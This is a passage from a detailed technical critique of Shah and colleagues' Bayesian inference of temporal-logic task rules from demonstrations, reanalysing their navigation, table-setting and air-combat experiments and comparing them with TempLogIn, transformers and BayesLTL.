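Shah and colleagues also tested forests and sets of chains in the full-order scenario. With few demonstrations, the forests came closer to the true rules and recovered more of the correct ordering constraints. With more demonstrations, the sets of chains recovered the rules exactly, but the forests still had not done so after 30.

This failure is surprising, because a single chain is one of the possible forests. If all the demonstrations follow the true order, and each pair of waypoints has been accessible together at least once, the published priors give the full order the following posterior probabilities:

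| Demonstrations | Sets of chains | Forests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The calculation contradicts both parts of the published result, because it predicts that the forests prior should do worse with few demonstrations and catch up long before 30. At 30 demonstrations, the true order is about 100 million times more probable than the next most probable candidate, a forest that specifies everything except the order of waypoints 3 and 4. The prior therefore cannot explain the failure. Either the sampler didn't find the best formula, or the program differed from its description. With four waypoints, the forests prior has only 64,000 candidate formulas, so enumerating them all could show which explanation is correct.

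Inference worked better in the other two scenarios. In the partial-order scenario, which the single-chain prior cannot represent, the true formula was among the five most probable under both remaining priors with ten or more demonstrations. In the no-order scenario, the true formula was the MAP formula under both priors, also with ten or more demonstrations. The forest prior gave more probability to formulas with unnecessary ordering constraints.

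Ten demonstrations is about the number one would expect to need if the agent chooses at random among the permitted orders. Five waypoints with no required order form ten pairs. If all the waypoints are accessible, an average of 0.6 pairs will have appeared in the same order every time after five demonstrations, and 0.02 after ten. More demonstrations are needed when some waypoints are inaccessible, because a demonstration that skips a waypoint gives no evidence about its place in the order.

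In the partial-order scenario, accidental regularities take more demonstrations to rule out. Waypoint 1 comes first in the fixed sequence, so a random order puts it before waypoint 2 three times out of four. The chance that every demonstration does so is 24% with five demonstrations and 6% with ten. Only the forest prior allows "1 before 2" to be added to the true rules without other constraints, which could explain some of the extra constraints under that prior.

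### People vary less than a simulated agent

Shah and colleagues don't say how their agent chose among the permitted orders, but it must have varied them, since the method could not otherwise have learned that the order was free. In *Efficient Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Human Demonstrations using Experiment Design*, Sobti, Shome and Kavraki (2023) found that people varied the order less in a similar task. They recruited 20 university students, who used a keyboard to steer a robot around a screen, visiting four coloured diamonds and avoiding two maroon rectangles. Each student received written instructions for one of four rules and gave ten demonstrations under each of three conditions, for a total of 600 across all students.

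In one condition, the layout stayed the same for all ten demonstrations, and the program inferred the rule using Shah and colleagues' method. The method worked well when the rule fixed the order of all four diamonds. When the order was free, the students tended to repeat nearly the same route, and the method inferred ordering constraints that didn't exist. It also failed to converge on the true rule when the only requirement was to visit blue before green.

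Random layouts helped because people prefer short routes, and changing the layout changes which order is shortest. Layouts designed to challenge the orderings inferred so far helped more, and with them the method reached a low error within ten demonstrations for every rule. This suggests the method's success in the original simulation depended on how the agent varied its route. The comparison isn't exact, because Sobti and colleagues rebuilt the method in different software, PyMC3, and combined the most probable version of each of the formula's three parts instead of taking the most probable complete formula.

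### The comparison with TempLogIn

Shah and colleagues ran only one competing method on the navigation task, TempLogIn, which Kong, Jones and Belta (2017) describe in *Temporal Logics for Learning and Detection of Anomalous Behavior*. It learns formulas in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for continuous measurements, in which "always" and "eventually" apply to time intervals. A typical clause is "between 0 and 4 seconds from now, the speed reaches at least 5". To find a formula, TempLogIn works through a graph of structures from simpler to more complex and optimises the numbers in each.

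With a limit of three clauses, TempLogIn finished in 33 minutes, but its formulas captured none of the navigation rules. With limits of five and ten clauses, it was still running when Shah and colleagues stopped it after 24 hours. Their own method took between 10 and 90 minutes.

The two methods solve different problems, because the user tells the Bayesian method what counts as reaching each waypoint, whereas TempLogIn has to discover it. Each of TempLogIn's basic statements compares a single coordinate with a number, so describing one waypoint even roughly, as a rectangle on the map, takes four statements, one for each side. Three clauses are therefore too few for one waypoint, let alone four waypoints. The threats are harder still to describe, because their positions change from one demonstration to the next. If TempLogIn received only the agent's coordinates, no fixed numbers could describe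 where the threats were. Its language also lacks "until", so it could express an order only indirectly, through time intervals.

The version of TempLogIn in the comparison had the advantage of learning from both acceptable and unacceptable executions, while the Bayesian method learned only from acceptable ones. But this also means that its goal is to separate the two groups, which a short formula can do well without listing all the rules. Shah and colleagues don't report how accurately TempLogIn's formulas classified the executions. Kong and colleagues also describe a version that needs no labels, but it detects unusual behaviour rather than inferring the rules of a task.

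Bombara, Vasile and colleagues (2016) had already presented a faster relative of TempLogIn in *A Decision Tree Approach to Data Classification using Signal Temporal Logic*. They point out that TempLogIn's search slows down because each new clause adds more parameters to optimise together. Their method instead builds the formula as a decision tree, with a small, fixed number of parameters to optimise at each branch. In one case study, they report classification performance 20 times better than earlier results with the TempLogIn approach.

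The most informative comparison would have been with a much simpler method that tests every possible clause over the same propositions and keeps those that no demonstration breaks. If the agent never breaks a rule, this method recovers the full order once each pair of waypoints has been accessible together in at least one demonstration. When no order is required, it returns exactly the true formula about 98% of the time from ten random demonstrations in which every waypoint is accessible. It would take seconds rather than minutes. The Bayesian method should have an advantage when demonstrations contain mistakes or are too few to settle the rules, but the navigation tests include no deliberate mistakes.

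### The reviewers' objections and the journal version

Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Shah and colleagues' paper criticised the experiments. One wrote that the tasks were too simple to match the paper's motivation, that people can often judge a task before they can perform it, because anyone who can judge whether a table is laid correctly can also lay one. The same reviewer objected that the results came from a single run, although demonstrations vary between people and between trials, and asked how the method would cope with motor control or with actions that have random effects.

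Another reviewer called the paper's "very weak experiments" its main problem and doubted that the method would scale to the video-game quests and multi-stage robot tasks the paper mentions. Part of this criticism seems to rest on a misunderstanding, since the reviewer wrote that the method must check all formulas of one length before longer ones, but the paper says this about TempLogIn. The third reviewer was favourable and considered the experiments suitable and apparently reproducible, given access to the data.

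The 2023 journal version mainly widens the range of tests. It adds the no-order scenario, so the three scenarios now cover full, partial and no ordering. It also reports how the sets of chains and the forests performed in the full-order scenario, which the 2018 poster had already done. The largest addition is a set of 24 simulated air-combat exercises with many aircraft on two sides, which an expert labelled as successes or failures. These exercises fit the original motivation better, because the true rules are unknown and judging the outcome takes expertise.

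Shah and colleagues don't state how many times they repeated each navigation test with new demonstrations or how much the results varied, so the objection about single runs still applies.

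## The table-setting study

In the navigation tests, the agent varied its order because it was programmed to. To test the method on people, Shah and colleagues recorded six participants setting a dinner table, for a total of 71 demonstrations. The participants used eight pieces: a large dinner plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a water glass and a mug. Marks on the table showed where each piece belonged, and the participants had to avoid touching a centrepiece. Shah and colleagues write in the journal version that they placed minimal constraints on the participants, but they don't report the instructions they gave.

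The food on the menu determined which pieces a meal needed. The journal version mentions eight such configurations and then, in the same paragraph, four. Four is more likely, because it matches Shah and colleagues' poster and fits both the reported total of 71 demonstrations and the statement that each participant gave several demonstrations of each configuration. Six participants demonstrating four configurations three times each would give 72 demonstrations, while eight configurations would give 96 even with only two demonstrations of each.

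### From poses to propositions

A motion-capture system recorded the pose (position and orientation) of each of the eight pieces and both wrists. Each pose takes six numbers, so the system produced 60 numbers at each instant. The labelling function reduces these to nine truth values that can change during a demonstration, one for each piece and one for the wrists. Eight more truth values, called the conditions, indicate which pieces the meal needs and stay fixed throughout.

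The labelling function uses task-space regions, which Berenson and others introduced for robot motion planning in 2011. Each piece has a reference frame, a set of axes attached to its correct place on the table. The program first expresses the measured pose of the piece relative to this frame:

T_relative = (T_frame)⁻¹ · T_piece

Here, T_frame and T_piece are the poses of the frame and the piece in room coordinates. The program then counts the piece as placed only if its position and rotation relative to the frame are within set tolerances. A round plate could be allowed any rotation on the spot, but a fork has to point the right way.

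The centrepiece has its own region, and the proposition *Clear* is false whenever either wrist is inside it. This is an imperfect substitute for detecting contact, because someone could knock the centrepiece over with a glass while both wrists stay outside the region, or move a wrist into the region without touching anything.

The tolerances can also affect whether a trace shows the order in which the plates and bowl were placed. In some configurations, the bowl stood on the small plate, which stood on the large plate, so a bowl placed directly on the table would be lower than its final position. With a tight vertical tolerance, that bowl would not count as placed, so no demonstration of those configurations could violate "small plate before bowl". With a looser tolerance, it would count as placed immediately, and the trace would show the mistake. Shah and colleagues don't give the tolerances,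 so it is unclear how much of this ordering came from the demonstrators' behaviour and how much from the definition of the propositions.

### Who stated the rules

The 12 clauses of the true formula cover the wrists (1), the placement of each required piece (8) and the order of large plate, small plate and bowl (3). The experimenters wrote these rules themselves from the propositions and the table configurations. They don't report asking the six participants what rules they were following, or whether they thought any order was compulsory. The study therefore measures agreement with the people who designed the task, whose rules may have differed from the participants'. If all six participants had believed that a fork must go down before a spoon, inferring that rule would have been correct but would still have counted as an error. *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks* (Shah, 2021),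 the doctoral thesis that grew out of this research, instead describes the goal as learning the specification the teacher intends.

The experimenters also supplied the lists of possible clauses, which made the task considerably easier. A formula that includes everything on both lists and no ordering constraints already contains nine of the 12 true clauses, so its Jaccard similarity to the true formula is 9/12, or 0.75. The method still has to find three ordering constraints and avoid adding any between the other 25 pairs of pieces.

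### The reported results

Shah and colleagues ran the inference on random subsets of the demonstrations with two priors, one over sets of chains and the other over forests. Their plots cover subsets of roughly 30 to 70 demonstrations, so the study doesn't show how well the method learns this task from only a few.

The 2018 paper states that, with sets of chains, the model "correctly identified the ground truth in all cases". The journal version claims only that the true formula was among the five most probable in all cases. This is a much weaker claim, because the true formula could be in fifth place with a tiny probability, in which case a robot that used only the MAP formula would follow different rules. The later wording may simply be more precise, since both papers plot the highest similarity among the top five formulas.

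With the forest prior, the inferred formulas contained ordering constraints that the task didn't have. When the program used all 71 demonstrations, "fork before spoon" was the only such constraint in the MAP formula.

### How strong was the habit?

Only four of the 71 demonstrations broke "fork before spoon", but this may overstate the strength of the habit, because the rule holds automatically when the meal lacks either piece. Shah and colleagues don't report how many of the 71 meals had both.

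| Configurations with both pieces | Demonstrations that could break the rule | Share with the spoon first |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 71 | 6% |
| Two | about 36 | about 11% |
| One | about 18 | about 22% |

In the last case, more than one in five of the relevant demonstrations would contradict the rule. The score would still include 67 successes for the rule, 53 of them from meals that provide no evidence about the order.

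The demonstrations are also not independent, although the likelihood treats them as if they were. Each participant gave about 12, and someone who once puts the fork down first will probably do so again. Suppose every meal needed all eight pieces, and each participant chose one permitted order at random and kept to it. Of the 25 pairs with no required order, all six participants would then place an average of 2.3 in the same order by chance.

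### Does either reading of ε explain the result?

The published failure score ε can be read as a factor or as a log penalty. The table compares the true formula with the same formula plus "fork before spoon". The scores are base-2 logarithms of the likelihood, so a difference of one means one likelihood is twice the other. All 71 demonstrations are assumed to satisfy the true formula.

| | True formula | With "fork before spoon" |
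|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 12 | 13 |
| Satisfying demonstrations | 71 | 67 |
| Score from successes | 71 × 12 = 852 | 67 × 13 = 871 |
| Total if ε is the factor itself | 852 | 871 + 4 × 6.7 ≈ 898 |
| Total if ε is a log penalty | 852 | 871 − 4 × 148 = 279 |

If ε is the factor, the extra rule multiplies the likelihood by about 2⁴⁶. If ε is a log penalty, the rule divides the likelihood by 2⁵⁷³. Both changes far outweigh the prior, which penalises the rule by a factor of only 10 under forests and 2.6 under sets of chains. The exact MAP formula should therefore include the rule under both priors if ε is the factor, and under neither if ε is a log penalty. Neither reading matches the 2018 paper, which reports the rule under forests but not under sets of chains.

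Changing the failure score would not make the extra rule win under forests alone, because the rule wins under forests when the score is above about 1/15 and under sets of chains when it is above about 1/21.

If ε is the factor, even the journal version's weaker claim seems hard to satisfy. That claim allows "fork before spoon" to also be in the best formula under sets of chains, but the true formula would be about 20 trillion times less probable than the formula with the extra rule. A well-mixed chain of 10,000 samples would practically never visit the true formula, so it could not be among the five most frequent.

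Reading ε as the factor has another problem. It tolerates so many failures that the MAP formula should contain more habits than the one reported. Once "fork before spoon" is in the formula, adding an order between two of the knife, the glass and the mug would raise the posterior under the forests prior even if that order failed in up to eight of the other 67 demonstrations. The MAP formula would contain no such order only if, for every pair, each of the two possible orders failed at least nine times. Each pair would then have to appear together in at least 18 of the 67 demonstrations, and if it appeared in only slightly more than 18, the two orders would have to be about equally common. This is possible, but it would be surprising if people had a strong habit for the fork and spoon and none for the other pieces.

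### Could poor sampling explain the rest?

If ε is the factor, poor sampling could explain the results under sets of chains. The sampler might have found the true formula and never added the extra rule, which would match the 2018 wording. Or it might have added the rule only after collecting enough samples of the true formula to put it in the top five, which would match the 2023 wording.

However, the sampler had fewer obstacles here than in the earlier example with four pieces, where a plate and a bowl separated the fork from the spoon. The table task has five pieces with no required order. Even if the chain of plates and bowl sits in the middle of the permutation, at least three of these five pieces are next to each other on one side of it. The sampler can therefore bring the fork and spoon together and join them. It would have to fail to do this, or do it late, for every subset of the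 demonstrations where the extra rule was favoured.

If ε is a log penalty, the sampler would have to make the opposite mistake and keep a bad rule under forests. This is harder to explain because the formula with "fork before spoon" scores 279, less than any formula with just four clauses that all 71 demonstrations satisfy. The sampler would therefore accept a proposal that removed the bad rule even if it also removed eight true clauses.

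The sampler could still get stuck if it rarely made such a proposal. The published program for forests stores each piece's position as the number of the tree it joins. If the spoon moves to a new tree of its own, the later trees shift by one, and a knife that had started its own tree might end up below the spoon. The proposal would then replace "fork before spoon" with "spoon before knife", a rule that might fail more often. Other changes to the permutation could free the sampler, but it might not find one in 10,000 steps.

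A third possibility is that the program used a failure score close to the point where the extra rule breaks even. For example, a failure score of 1/16 would cancel four successes for a single clause, which is one interpretation of the stated aim. The formula with the extra rule would then score 871 − 16 = 855, making its likelihood eight times that of the true formula. With the priors included, the extra rule would be about three times as probable as its absence under sets of chains, and 0.8 times as probable under forests.

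With such a close result, the true formula would easily be among the top five under either prior, and a small sampling error could decide which formula came first under the forests prior. This score would also add to the true formula only orderings with at most four exceptions, which would explain why just one was added. The explanation fits the journal version well, but the printed value of ε doesn't produce such a score on either reading.

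### What a similarity of 90% allows

The formula with "fork before spoon" contains all 12 true clauses and one false one, so its similarity is 12/13, or 92%. It therefore meets the "over 90%" similarity that Shah and colleagues claim in both abstracts. (The conclusion of the journal version instead says "up to 90%".) Several other formulas have nearly the same similarity but very different effects:

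| Change to the true formula | Similarity | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add "fork before spoon" | 12/13 = 0.92 | Rejects a correctly set table if the spoon went down first |
| Omit the wrist clause | 11/12 = 0.92 | Allows people to reach into the centrepiece's region |
| Omit "the spoon reaches its place" | 11/12 = 0.92 | Accepts a table without the spoon |
| Omit "small plate before bowl" | 11/12 = 0.92 | Allows the bowl to go down before the small plate |
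| Omit "the small plate reaches its place" | 11/12 = 0.92 | None, because "small plate before bowl" already requires it |

The similarity alone therefore doesn't show whether a robot would set the table properly. More useful measures would be the share of correct executions that the inferred formula rejects and the share of incorrect ones that it accepts. Shah and colleagues could have estimated the first by inferring the rules from some of the 71 demonstrations and testing them on the rest. Estimating the second would have required demonstrations with deliberate mistakes, which the study doesn't include.

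The simple method of keeping every clause that no demonstration breaks would reject "fork before spoon" because of its four exceptions. It would recover the true formula exactly from the full dataset if all the demonstrations followed the true rules and every pair without a required order appeared in both orders at least once. The Bayesian method is designed to tolerate exceptions, and it did worse under forests because it accepted "fork before spoon", which was not a true rule, despite those exceptions.

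### Are extra orderings harmless?

Shah and colleagues are right that extra orderings "do not induce incorrect behaviors" if the robot can satisfy the whole formula. An execution that satisfies all 13 clauses also satisfies the 12 true ones, so a robot that puts the fork down first has set the table correctly.

The extra rule causes problems when the robot cannot satisfy it. Suppose the meal needs a fork, but the only fork is in the dishwasher. Under the true rules, the robot can place the other seven pieces and add the fork later. Under the inferred rules, it also has to hold back the spoon, so if the fork never turns up, the table lacks two pieces instead of one. In MIT News' *Showing robots how to do your chores*, Ankit Shah describes a similar problem in later experiments with a robot. When the fork was hidden, the robot set the rest of the table and added the fork once it appeared. Shah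 explains that without this flexibility, the robot "would get stuck" waiting to place the fork.

A person helping the robot can cause a worse problem by putting the spoon down first. This breaks "fork before spoon" permanently, since picking the spoon up again doesn't change the history. If the robot's only goal is to satisfy the inferred formula, it has already failed and gains nothing by placing the remaining pieces or avoiding the centrepiece.

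Extra orderings also do harm when the formula is used to judge other people's work, which was the original motivation for the method. The MAP formula would reject four of the six participants' 71 demonstrations, an error rate of about 6%, although the program inferred it from those demonstrations and Shah and colleagues assumed that all of them were acceptable. In meals with both a fork and a spoon, the error rate would be 50% for someone who chooses between them at random and 100% for someone who always starts with the spoon. The formula would therefore be least reliable for people whose habits differ from those of the demonstrators.

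Shah and colleagues suggest in the journal version that a preference for longer chains may have led the forests prior to reject more of the successful missions in tests on air-combat exercises. This is hard to reconcile with the view that extra orderings are harmless.

Keeping the whole distribution would help only if the true formula retained a reasonable probability. With a failure score of 1/16, the distribution would show uncertainty about the fork and spoon, which a robot could take into account. If the score is ε, the distribution would give the extra rule a probability of almost 100%, so a robot using it would make the same mistake as one using only the MAP formula.

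### Telling a habit from a rule

Shah, Li and Shah (2019) describe a similar ambiguity in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*. If a teacher always puts the dishes down before the cutlery, this could be a coincidence or a social convention, and they argue that an ideal learner would consider both explanations. The likelihood in the table study makes this difficult because it assumes that people without a rule choose their order at random. Under that assumption, 71 demonstrations in the same order are 2⁷¹ times more probable with a rule than without one.

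A model could allow for habits by assuming that, without a rule, people put the fork down first with some unknown probability h. If every value of h between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the probability of seeing the same order n times is

∫₀¹ hⁿ dh = 1/(n + 1)

If people never break a rule, the probability that all 71 demonstrations follow it is 1. The demonstrations would therefore favour a rule by a factor of 72, instead of more than two sextillion. A prior that gave habits a high enough probability could outweigh this evidence.

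The four exceptions also help distinguish a rule from a habit, because we can compare their number with how often people break the undisputed rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 71 meals needed both a fork and a spoon. If people break genuine rules 5% of the time, the observed pattern of 67 fork-first and four spoon-first demonstrations is about 14 times more probable under a rule than under a habit. If they break them only 1% of the time, the pattern is about three times more probable under a habit. At 0.1%, it is about 15,000 times more probable under a habit.

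The other clauses can help estimate how often people break genuine rules. If all 71 demonstrations satisfied the 12 true clauses, people almost never broke them, and four exceptions to "fork before spoon" would strongly suggest that it was a habit rather than a rule. This inference isn't possible with the published likelihood, which uses a fixed failure score instead of estimating that rate from the data.

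Even this improved model would treat a habit without exceptions as a probable rule. The most direct solution would have been to ask the six participants whether the spoon could go down first. Their answers would also have shown whether they agreed with the experimenters' rules.

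## Learning from executions labelled acceptable or unacceptable

A person who knows the rules can teach them by judging executions as well as by performing them. The 2018 version of the method learned only from acceptable demonstrations. In the journal version, Shah and colleagues label every execution 1 for acceptable or 0 for unacceptable, and add a likelihood for the unacceptable ones. They keep the same templates, priors and sampler.

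### The likelihood of an unacceptable execution

The derivation starts from the same 2ᴺ combinations of truth values that N clauses can have. An execution satisfies the formula in one of these combinations and breaks it in the other 2ᴺ − 1. If the formula is the true rule and an unacceptable execution is equally likely to show any of the forbidden combinations, each has a probability of 1/(2ᴺ − 1). Without a rule, each would have a probability of 1/2ᴺ. A formula that correctly rejects the execution therefore scores in proportion to

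2ᴺ / (2ᴺ − 1)

A formula that wrongly accepts it gets the failure score ε. (The journal's text puts the number of forbidden combinations at 2ᴺ, but the equation beside it uses 2ᴺ − 1.)

| Clauses in the formula | Score for accepting an acceptable execution | Score for rejecting an unacceptable one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.14 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1.0002 |

A formula with 12 clauses forbids nearly every combination, so each forbidden execution is hardly more probable than it would be without a rule. A one-clause formula forbids only half of the combinations, so each forbidden one is twice as probable. Unacceptable executions therefore favour short formulas, but only slightly. Between one clause and 12, an acceptable execution favours the longer formula by a factor of 2,048, and an unacceptable one favours the shorter by a factor of just under two. Between 12 clauses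 and 13, it would take about 5,700 unacceptable executions to offset one acceptable execution. Shah and colleagues note that for longer formulas this likelihood is almost the same as the complexity-independent one.

An execution labelled unacceptable lowers the probability of the formulas that accept it. In the two-subtask example, three people did a and then b, and the probability that a has to come first was about 90%. Suppose a fourth person does b first and someone labels that execution unacceptable. Every formula without the ordering constraint accepts it and incurs the failure score, which is 2⁻¹² if ε is a log penalty, so the probability that a has to come first rises above 99.99%. When the fourth execution counted as acceptable, the same calculation gave "both, in any order" a probability of 97%.

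The printed value of ε cannot be the factor itself here, because it is always greater than 2, which is the highest possible score for a correct rejection. If the program used it as a factor, every unacceptable execution would count in favour of the formulas that wrongly accept it.

### What such labels can correct

Acceptable executions count against formulas that are too strict, and unacceptable ones count against formulas that are too permissive. Adding a clause to a formula never makes it accept more executions, so unacceptable executions cannot show that a clause is superfluous. For example, a hundred badly laid tables in the table study would not have counted against "fork before spoon", since only an acceptable table with the spoon placed first can do that.

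They can, however, protect a true rule from a teacher's slip. Suppose again that a wrist strays too close to the centrepiece in one of 71 table-setting demonstrations that all count as acceptable. On the logarithmic reading of ε, this was enough to remove the wrist clause, because the formula without it fitted every demonstration. Now add one execution that someone labels unacceptable, in which the wrist was the only problem. The formula without the clause wrongly accepts it and pays the same penalty of 2⁻¹⁴⁸. The base-2 logarithms of the two likelihoods become

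- with the wrist clause: 70 × 12 − 148 = 692
- without it: 71 × 11 − 148 = 633

One well-chosen bad example is therefore enough to keep the rule.

An unacceptable execution is more informative when it breaks fewer clauses. The 12 true clauses of the table task have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets. An execution that breaks only the wrist rule excludes every subset without that clause, which is half of them. Someone who puts nothing on the table and reaches across the centrepiece breaks all 12 clauses, but this execution excludes only the empty subset, because any single clause is enough to reject it. The likelihood assumes that unacceptable executions are a random selection of forbidden ones, most of which would break many clauses and so provide little information, whereas a teacher who wants to be understood would choose near misses.

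### An expert judges 24 air-combat exercises

Shah and colleagues tested the extended method on large-force exercises, simulated air battles for training combat pilots. In each one, 18 friendly aircraft faced a varying number of enemy aircraft and ground-based threats. Eight were escorts, eight attacked air defences, and two strike aircraft had to bomb a ground target within a set time window. The researchers ran 24 exercises in a military simulator, and an expert acting as mission commander decided for each one whether the friendly side had achieved three objectives:

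1. gain and maintain air superiority
2. destroy the assigned target within the time window
3. lose no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft

This test measures agreement with a person's verdicts, whereas the earlier tests measured agreement with a formula. But the labels come from one commander, so the study does not measure how much experts agree with each other.

Experts also helped to define the 11 propositions, which were the only information about the battle that the method received. Five were candidates for rules that always hold: friendly losses stay below 25%, 50% and 75%, no strike aircraft comes under fire, and none is shot down. Six were candidate subtasks: enemy losses reach 50%, 75% and 100%, the strike aircraft enter the on-target phase of their flight, they release their last weapon, and the target is hit.

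For the main test, Shah and colleagues used four-fold cross-validation. They divided the exercises into four groups of six, inferred the rules from three groups, predicted the expert's verdicts on the fourth, and repeated this with each group held out in turn. They measured accuracy by the weighted F1 score. The F1 score for one verdict is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of missions correctly predicted to have that verdict, FP the number wrongly predicted to have it, and FN the number wrongly predicted not to have it. The weighted score averages the F1 scores for "achieved" and "failed", weighting each by the number of missions to which the expert gave that verdict.

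For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained neural networks on the same sequences of truth values. Two were recurrent networks, an LSTM and its two-directional variant (Bi-LSTM), which read a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward. The third was a transformer, which can relate any step directly to any other. "Coupled" versions also learned to divide each mission into its four phases, which they expected to help.

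| Objective | LSTM and Bi-LSTM, with or without coupling | Transformer | Transformer, coupled | Bayesian method, sets of chains | Bayesian method, forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air superiority | 0.53 | **0.86** | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Target destroyed | 0.53 | **0.75** | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Losses within 25% | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.82 | **0.88** | **0.88** |

The transformer beat the Bayesian method on two of the three objectives. The 2021 preprint compared the Bayesian method only with the recurrent networks, and concluded that it agrees with the expert more closely than supervised learning does. The journal version repeats this conclusion, although its own table contradicts it. Its discussion section more cautiously describes the method and the transformer as equivalent.

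The recurrent networks were very weak competitors because, as Shah and colleagues observed, they predicted the most common verdict every time, even on the missions they had trained on. A program that always answers "achieved" scores 0.53 if 16 of the 24 missions succeeded and 0.48 if 15 did. Both scores match the table exactly.

F1 scores are hard to picture with so few missions, but the preprint gives them to three decimal places and pools the predictions from all four groups, so one can work back to the number of mistakes:

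| Objective | F1, sets of chains | Missions judged correctly | Correct if the answer is always "achieved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air superiority | 0.674 | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Target destroyed | 0.712 | 17 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Losses within 25% | 0.877 | 21 of 24 | 15 of 24 |

For air superiority, the method was right no more often than always giving the same answer would be. It scored a higher F1 because it correctly rejected some failed missions, although it also wrongly rejected an equal number of successful ones. By a similar but rougher conversion, the transformer classified about 20 or 21 missions correctly for air superiority, 18 for the target and 20 for losses. It therefore leads by four or five missions on air superiority. The other two differences are about one mission each, too small to rank the methods.

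In the comparison between the two priors, the forests score 0.676 on the second objective in the preprint, which means eight mistakes instead of seven. This difference of one mission is also too small to support Shah and colleagues' explanation that the forests favour longer chains.

### Training on successful missions only

Failed missions may be rare or unavailable, so Shah and colleagues also tested learning from successes alone. For each objective, they trained on 80% of the successful missions and tested on the remaining 20% and all the failed ones. They reported F1 and the true negative rate, the share of failed missions correctly rejected.

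| Objective | Transformer, F1 | Transformer, true negative rate | Bayesian method, F1 | Bayesian method, true negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air superiority | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Target destroyed | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Losses within 25% | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The transformer accepted every mission. The Bayesian method rejected more than half of the failures on each objective, although it was given only successes to learn from. The size principle explains this because it favours restrictive formulas, and a restrictive formula that fits the successes will also exclude many failures.

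Shah and colleagues write that their model "vastly outperformed" the transformer here, but its F1 score on air superiority was lower than the transformer's. The reason is clearer when the scores are converted to numbers of missions. The journal's table describes the F1 scores as weighted, but with four successful and eight failed missions in the test set, the transformer's 0.50 fits only the plain F1 for "achieved". On that basis, the Bayesian method rejected five of the eight failures of air superiority but also two of the four successes. For the second objective, it rejected all eight failures and two of the four successes. A high true negative rate is easy to get by being strict, since a program that rejected every mission would score 1.00.

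The transformer was also bound to fail this test, because a classifier trained on only one label has no basis for predicting another. A fairer comparison would have been with a method designed for one kind of example, such as keeping every clause that no successful mission breaks. That method would also reject failures, and the study doesn't show whether the Bayesian method does so any better.

### The inferred rules and the stated objectives

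The commander can read a formula, which gives it a clear advantage over a neural network. Shah and colleagues ran the method on all 24 missions with the sets-of-chains prior and listed the contents of the MAP formula for each objective.

| Objective | Must always hold | Must happen | Required order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air superiority | Friendly losses below 25%; strike aircraft never under fire or shot down | 75% of enemy aircraft shot down; strike aircraft enter on-target phase and release weapons | 50% of enemy aircraft shot down before weapons release |
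| Target destroyed | Friendly losses below 50%; strike aircraft never shot down | All enemy aircraft shot down; strike aircraft enter on-target phase and release weapons; target hit | All enemy aircraft shot down before the time window closes |
| Losses within 25% | Friendly losses below 25%; strike aircraft never under fire or shot down | 75% of enemy aircraft shot down; strike aircraft enter on-target phase and release weapons | None |

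Much of this makes sense. Air superiority should mean that the strike aircraft can operate undisturbed, and the formula for the second objective includes the essential clause, that the target is hit. It also requires the friendly side to shoot down every enemy aircraft, which Shah and colleagues concede "would seem unnecessary". The time window is harder to explain because none of the 11 propositions records when it closes, so the ordering clause must stand for a related event, such as the last weapons release.

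The third objective is the most revealing because a single clause, "losses stay below 25%", expresses it exactly. With 18 aircraft, this allows four losses (22%) but not five (28%). If the commander applied the stated limit, that clause alone would reproduce the verdict on every mission. The method found this clause but added several more. A mission in which the strike aircraft turned back without firing and no aircraft were lost would fail the inferred rule. Shah and colleagues explain that the requirements about weapons and enemy losses entered the formula because they often accompanied success. They count the clauses about the safety of the strike aircraft as correct, but the objective doesn't require these either, since losing both strike aircraft would mean losses of only 11%.

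The formula for this objective is the same as the one for air superiority, but without the ordering clause. Missions that went well tended to go well in every respect, and the complexity-based likelihood gives a higher score to formulas that treat each of these successes as a rule. The failed missions could not correct this, because if a mission lost six aircraft and also had a strike aircraft under fire, a formula that rejects it for the wrong reason still receives full credit.

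On the 24 missions they were learned from, these formulas had F1 scores of 0.959, 0.918 and 0.959. Under cross-validation, which tests formulas on unseen missions, the scores fell to 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88. A score of 0.959 corresponds to a single mistake, and the exact value is consistent with the formula rejecting one successful mission. For the third objective, a superfluous clause probably caused that mistake. This is another sign that the program's penalty was milder than the logarithmic reading of ε implies, because a penalty of 2⁻¹⁰⁴, the value for this task, should have removed any superfluous clause that a successful mission violated.

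A reader can spot and delete the clause about shooting down every enemy aircraft, which is impossible with a transformer's weights. But the reader must already know the objective well enough to recognise what doesn't belong.

### BayesLTL: explaining the difference between two sets

Four years before the journal version, Kim, Muise, Shah and colleagues (2019) presented a Bayesian model that learns from both kinds of example in *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*. Ankit Shah and Julie Shah are among its authors. The model, BayesLTL, searches for a formula that holds in one set of plans and fails in another, in order to explain how the sets differ rather than to state all the rules of a task. If one group of users books flights before hotels and another does the reverse, a single clause about the order fully explains the difference, even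 if both groups follow many other rules.

BayesLTL has seven templates, in which p and q stand for propositions:

| Template | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Global | p holds throughout |
| Eventuality | p holds at some step |
| At most once | p holds during at most one unbroken stretch |
| Stability | p becomes true once and then stays true |
| Until | p holds until q becomes true, which it must |
| Response | whenever p holds, q holds at some later step |
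| Precedence | p does not hold unless q came first |

BayesLTL's library includes a response template, which Shah and colleagues' does not. Its precedence template is also more flexible than their ordering constraint, because "plate before bowl" does not require a plate to be placed. But all the clauses of a formula must come from the same template, so BayesLTL could not express the dinner-table rules, which combine three kinds of clause. Even with this restriction, 15 propositions allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 formulas for a template with one blank and 2²²⁵ for a template with two.

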